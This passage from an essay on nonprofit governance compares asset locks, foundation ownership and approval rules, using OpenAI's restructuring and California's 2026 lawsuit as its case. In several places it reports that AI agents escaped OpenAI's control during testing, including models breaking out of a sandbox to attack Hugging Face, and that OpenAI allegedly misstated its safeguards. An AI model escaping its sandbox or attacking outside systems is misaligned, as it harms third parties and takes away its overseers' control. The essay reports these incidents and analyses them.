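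After the trial, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI urged Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California director speaks for the coalition. Bonta could have used that evidence in a case under charity law, but the suit he filed six months after the verdict was about something else.

### The states' investigations and suits

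A coalition of 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI in June 2026, days after the company filed confidentially to go public. The article *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects as user safety, data practices and child protection. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a longer list from the *Wall Street Journal*, which includes advertising, health data, elderly users and chatbots that flatter people. Neither list mentions charitable assets.

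Some states have sued OpenAI over similar concerns. Florida was the first, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida's complaint accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers, and the Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

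Delaware and California are different because their attorneys general also oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI, about a year after clearing its restructuring. A subpoena demands information without alleging wrongdoing, so Delaware could still bring a claim under charity law, under consumer law or under neither.

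California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, naming the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. The suit followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing, including the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and misled the public about them.

The complaint's title cites only California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as when a factory fouls a town's air. The California Attorney General does not mention the memorandum or the Foundation's duties as a charity in the opening paragraphs, which lay out the state's case. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use it to raise breaches of other laws, but press accounts of the suit describe no such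 claim.

Bonta also says that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

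OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs' failures may show that the problem is hard to solve, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on either account.

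### Whether being a nonprofit made a difference

OpenAI's nonprofit status gave California and Delaware leverage over it in 2025. An ordinary company can usually exchange one kind of share for another without asking an attorney general. By January 2025, California was using its oversight of charities to ask how OpenAI planned to transfer the nonprofit's assets, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The leverage also extended beyond money. Both attorneys general pressed OpenAI about harm to children while they were still reviewing the restructuring, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

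Much of that leverage ended when the deal closed. The 42 states relied on powers they could use against any technology company, and California's suit would be much the same if OpenAI had never been a charity.

The memorandum was supposed to give California better information about OpenAI than it would have about an ordinary firm, through regular meetings with the Foundation and the PBC. Yet Bonta had to use subpoenas, and he says he still got very little. The meetings may have been useful in ways outsiders can't see, and lawyers preparing a case need documents as well as conversations. But if OpenAI had been open at those meetings, it would hardly have taken a formal investigation to reveal its count of more than 80 incidents.

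Musk's suit produced more, and he could bring it only because OpenAI had once taken charitable gifts. But an early investor in an ordinary company would probably have had more power than he did. If Musk had invested his $38 million in such a company, he would have expected shares, a vote and a contract, and he would not have spent a year and a half arguing about whether a court could hear his case.

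Charity law also offers remedies that California has not asked for, such as removing directors or ordering the asset transfer that the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners wanted. Bonta is seeking orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of money it obtained improperly, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $5 billion if misleading each of a million customers did. Some of that $5 billion would come from the OpenAI Foundation's charitable funds.

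Bonta had sensible reasons for choosing these laws. To win under charity law, he would probably have to show that directors failed in their duty, but employees made the known decisions about the tests. Challenging the restructuring would be even harder, because he had agreed not to oppose it unless OpenAI misled him or broke the terms.

His choice does not affect the gains from the restructuring. In the earlier illustration, an insider stayed honest because enforcement could take away what they would make from a conversion. A court could fine OpenAI heavily and order it to test its models more safely without taking away the shares that investors and employees received in 2025. Musk's suit did put those shares at risk, but it failed because he waited too long to file it.

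## What would make a nonprofit's promise harder to undo?

OpenAI irrevocably dedicated its property to charity in 2015, and ten years later investors and employees owned about three-quarters of the business. To make its promise harder to undo, a nonprofit needs either a rule that insiders cannot change or somebody outside the organisation who can refuse to allow a change. The main designs address different weaknesses.

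| Design | What it blocks | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory asset lock | Becoming an ordinary company; giving assets away cheaply | A regulator | Selling the business at a fair price |
| Foundation ownership | A takeover by investors | The foundation's board and a state supervisor | Pay and insider deals inside the company |
| Outside approval | Conversions and transfers of control | A court or official | Deals too small to need approval |
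| Separate boards | Directors judging their own work | The nonprofit's directors | Pressure from staff and investors |
| Wider standing | Breaches that outsiders notice | Donors, patrons or a named guardian | Breaches that outsiders never see |

### Britain's asset lock

Britain created the community interest company (CIC) in 2005. A CIC can have shareholders but must work for the benefit of a community. Each CIC has an asset lock, a legal rule that keeps its assets in charitable or community use whatever happens to the company. According to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, nobody can remove the lock. A CIC can close down or become a charity, but it can never become an ordinary company. It can transfer assets only for their full market value, to another organisation with an asset lock, or for the community's benefit.

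Private shareholders can receive no more than 35% of a CIC's profits as dividends. If it closes, they get back what they paid for their shares, plus any unpaid dividend. For example, if investors put £1 million into a CIC that has £20 million left after closing and paying its debts, they receive £1 million and the other £19 million stays in community use. They can't get round this by selling their shares back to the CIC at a higher price. Directors who take unreasonable pay may also be breaching the asset lock.

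An American charity's assets are locked too, but it has to bring in investors through a subsidiary, where the lock doesn't apply. Investors in a community interest company (CIC) hold shares in the locked organisation itself. OpenAI's capped-profit partnership tried to do something similar by contract, but OpenAI and its investors later agreed to drop the caps, which a CIC and its shareholders have no power to do.

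But the government can change the limits, and has done so. The rules once capped a share's yearly dividend at 20% of what the investor had paid for it, in addition to the 35% limit. The law firm Muckle LLP describes a proposal to drop the per-share limit because having two limits was cumbersome, and only the 35% limit remains.

A founder who paid £1 for all the shares can therefore take 35% of the profits every year. In the earlier illustration, cutting quality yielded 100, and the insider counted the personal cost as 60. An insider who takes 35 of the 100 as dividends and the rest as perquisites gains 61, slightly more than that cost, so the promise fails. It might hold with other invented numbers, but this founder clearly has more to gain from cheating than a nonprofit's insider, who would gain only 40.

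The lock also allows a CIC to sell its assets at a fair price. It could sell its nursing home to a chain and spend the money on another service for the community, which would leave the residents no better protected than patients of a converted hospital.

The regulator of community interest companies (CICs) has strong powers, including the power to have an official hold a CIC's property for safekeeping. But it reported no formal investigations in the year to March 2025, when there were 37,081 CICs (Regulator of Community Interest Companies, 2025). It received 36 complaints and spent £380,212, about £10 for each CIC. It collected roughly £93,000 more than that in fees. The Charity Commission has about £220 for each charity it oversees in England and Wales, based on figures in Preston (2026), *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*.

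None of the 36 complaints concerned a transfer of assets. That could mean the lock works, but Preston thinks there are few complaints because most people don't know the regulator exists. Social Enterprise UK, which represents such businesses, once wrote to the regulator with concerns that some CICs had closed and put their remaining assets to private use, according to Muckle LLP.

### Foundations that own companies

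In northern Europe, nonprofit foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the engineering group Bosch. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) explains that these foundations have no members or owners and cannot be dissolved, so nobody can vote to wind one up and share out what it owns. In Denmark, a government agency supervises them.

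As long as the foundation keeps its majority of the votes, investors cannot take over the company. They can still own shares and receive dividends, so the company can raise money. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, except that its directors may give up the special shares that give it control.

In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen and Poulsen (2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. These companies also score higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment.

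This is useful evidence that a company can last without owners who want its profits, but weaker evidence that the company does its work well. A firm with little debt is less likely to go bankrupt even if it is mediocre, and keeping managers for longer can reflect patience or a board that won't dismiss its friends. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already strong.

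The evidence on performance also needs careful reading. Thomsen and Rose point out that foundations control successful international companies, but a list of successes doesn't show how the average foundation-owned company performs. Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership can bring superior results on sustainability if the company has exceptional leadership and robust governance, but those conditions would help almost any company.

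Foundations have also paid for some of this research. Nine of them, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, helped fund the project behind Kuhn and Thomsen (2018), *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms*. Confirmation from researchers with other funding would be valuable, though the foundations' support is no reason to dismiss the findings.

The design's main weakness is that the foundation's wealth depends on one business. The trustees of the Milton Hershey School tried to reduce that risk by selling the business, and the attorney general stopped them. Foundation ownership also does little to limit pay or contracts with insiders, since the company records these like any other expense.

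### Approval in place of notice

Under OpenAI's memorandum, California's attorney general gets notice of a change of control but has to go to court to stop it. When a deal needs approval, the insiders have to persuade someone else before it can go ahead. ICANN could stop the sale of the .org registry because the sale needed its approval. Nonprofit hospitals also convert less often in states with stricter conversion laws.

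The *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), a proposed ballot measure that never reached voters, would have required approval for giving up control as well as for selling assets. A nonprofit that controlled a converted company could not have surrendered, sold or diluted its power without a court's permission. The court would have had to find that other protections for the mission were adequate, and that either fair value went to charitable purposes or a large fee went to a state fund. The measure also covered new shares that weakened the nonprofit's control, so insiders could not have reduced that control in small steps.

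The price condition may do more good than the power to refuse. In the illustration, the promise stopped being credible once the chance of conversion passed 40%. If insiders are certain to apply, a court would have to refuse more than 60% of applications to keep the promise credible. But if the court approves every application and makes sure that the full value goes to charity, insiders gain nothing by converting.

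Approval takes time and legal fees, and the person who gives it may care about something other than the mission. Requiring approval from a court instead of an elected official reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. For example, the judge who halted the Hershey sale cited the likely harm to employees and the community.

### Boards with no shared members

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Ramarao's measure would have allowed only one shared director, so at least eight would have had to leave one board or the other. Three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors would also have needed to be independent, with no job at the company or material financial tie to it in the previous three years. (The exception for one shared director could never have applied. That director had to count as independent, and the definition of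 independence excluded anyone on the company's board.)

Separate boards make it easier to dismiss the company's directors, because nobody has to vote to remove themselves. But the nonprofit's directors know less about the business and may depend on the company's managers for information. The measure would have let the nonprofit send observers to the company's board meetings, as the OpenAI Foundation already does with Kolter and Christiano.

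There is little direct evidence on how well separation works. Separation has limits, because staff can still force a mostly independent board to give way, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, uses a trust to separate control from ownership. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its stock market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the trustees cannot directly hold the company's shares. Control and ownership are less separate at OpenAI, where the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and also owns a large stake in it. The Anthropic trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, and the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic was never a charity, so an attorney general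 would have no charitable promise to enforce if the trust's powers were weakened. Both arrangements depend on people who could agree to change them, though OpenAI has more outside supervision.

### More people who can sue

Most donors and patrons cannot sue a charity's directors under present law. Hansmann proposed letting patrons sue, but the proposal gave them little financial reason to do so. Ramarao's measure would have let any California resident sue, along with donors to the original charity, current and former employees, and organisations with a related mission. A successful plaintiff would have received legal fees and between 25% and 50% of the penalties, and the rest would have gone to a state fund.

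This would probably produce more cases, though not necessarily ones that would help the charity. If the nonprofit paid the penalty, a large part of that money would go to the plaintiff. Competitors could sue too, and Elon Musk would have qualified to sue as a donor. The measure required plaintiffs to give 60 days' notice and barred them from suing if the attorney general was already pursuing the same violations.

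A nonprofit could instead name a guardian in its charter, such as a university or another charity, with the right to see its contracts and sue it. This would avoid a crowd of plaintiffs and would not depend on an official who has thousands of other charities to watch. A guardian that received OpenAI's documents in 2019 might have challenged the transfer of its assets within the time limit that Musk missed. But the founders choose the guardian and could pick a friend, and somebody has to pay for its work.

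### What California tried

In March 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control, Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced the bill AB 501. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reports that it covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in revenue over any five years. The bill would have barred them from converting to a company or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition supporting it, according to Marcus's *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*.

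The ban on converting might not have covered OpenAI, because its nonprofit was going to stay a nonprofit while the business beneath it changed form. That would have depended on whether the nonprofit's exchange of its rights for shares counted as a sale.

On 3 April, ten days after introducing the bill, Papan replaced its whole text with provisions about liens on aircraft, so nobody had to decide on the original proposal. The change came without an announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). AB 501 changed again before becoming law in September 2026. It now raises the penalty for filing false liens from $5,000 to $15,000, according to GovBuddy's *AB 501*.

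Supporters of stronger rules then turned to the ballot. Poornima Ramarao filed the first version of her measure in December 2025, with backing from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, that version would have let a new state board reverse conversions made since January 2024, including OpenAI's. The version she filed in January 2026 focused more on regulating converted organisations from then on.

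That version was still very ambitious. A company that gave up nonprofit control without permission would have owed a fee at least equal to the market value of its charitable assets. It would also have needed the new board's approval before materially expanding what its AI could do. This rule went well beyond holding a nonprofit to its promise. In effect, it required a licence for AI development, but only for companies that had once been charities. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimated the yearly cost at millions to tens of millions of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would have covered most of it. The office also doubted that every provision would be constitutional.

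Ramarao needed 546,651 signatures. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that the average cost per required signature was $15.08 in 2024. At that rate, the signatures would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for money. It did not collect enough signatures, and the California Secretary of State recorded the measure's failure on 14 August 2026.

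Alexander Oldham, who had no experience with political campaigns, proposed two other measures to regulate AI companies. One would have set up a commission to hold AI nonprofits and public benefit corporations to their stated purposes. He withdrew both in February 2026 after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he blamed pressure from OpenAI and said he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots.

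These failures show how hard it is to pass a law aimed at one powerful organisation after it has announced its plans. A general law passed earlier would have been easier to defend as fair, but fewer people would have had a reason to campaign for it. The failures don't show that voters oppose stronger rules, because voters never got to decide.

### The case against stronger locks

A lock makes raising money more expensive. Suppose an investor pays £1 million for all the shares in a risky venture that will earn £5 million a year if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Suppose also that buyers will pay ten times the yearly income from the shares.

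| Rule | Most the investor can receive each year | Value of the shares after success | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | £5 million | £50 million | 1 in 50 |
| CIC with the 35% cap | £1.75 million | £17.5 million | About 1 in 18 |
| CIC with the old double cap | £200,000 | £2 million | 1 in 2 |

The old cap would have ruled out nearly every risky project. Relaxing it made risky investment more plausible, but it also gave founders who own shares more to gain from cheating. No level of the cap avoids both problems.

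OpenAI, for example, needed a lot of capital. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist that nonprofit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise money and pay employees in equity. A permanent lock in 2015 might have kept OpenAI true to its promise but small, while competitors with no charitable duty built the same technology. Whether that would have been worse for the public depends on how much good OpenAI's charitable duty did.

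A rule that stops insiders from abandoning a useful mission also stops them from abandoning one that nobody needs any more. Courts can release a charity from an outdated purpose, but only after somebody has paid for the case. A board that nobody can remove may be complacent rather than loyal to the mission.

Some founders will avoid a legal form they can never leave. That is partly a benefit, because the lock also deters people who hope to convert later. The CIC shows that a permanent lock need not deter most people. Founders registered a record 8,376 CICs in the year to March 2025, even though CICs do not receive the same tax benefits as charities. But the examples in the regulator's report include a repair workshop and a network of swimming groups, which need little capital, and only 120 existing companies became CICs that year. This is very weak evidence about whether the founder of a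 hospital chain or an AI laboratory would accept the same terms.

Another weakness of a restriction imposed by a single state is that founders can incorporate elsewhere. Ramarao's measure tried to keep organisations from leaving by charging its large fee to any that cut ties with California and stopped complying. The threat of the fee might have kept OpenAI from leaving, but it would also have given future founders a reason not to start research charities in California.

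### What a lock on assets does not secure

An organisation can treat people badly without taking any assets out of community use. Britain's Fundraising Regulator, which handles complaints about charitable appeals, received 73 complaints about community interest companies (CICs) in the year to August 2025. They were mostly about fundraisers' behaviour, pressure to donate, missing licences and misleading claims. Courts have fined one CIC, Inside Success Union, and the directors of another, We R Blighty, over unlicensed collections.

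The same gap exists in care. A locked nursing home cannot hand its savings to investors, but its managers can still leave too few nurses on the night shift, out of laziness or to save money for a new building. The lock reduces their reward for understaffing, but only inspectors, relatives or conscientious staff can notice it when it happens.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, because the models could have broken out of their sandbox just as easily if the Foundation had owned every share in the company. To prevent the attack, somebody would have had to know about the suspicious activity on 27 June and be willing to stop the tests.
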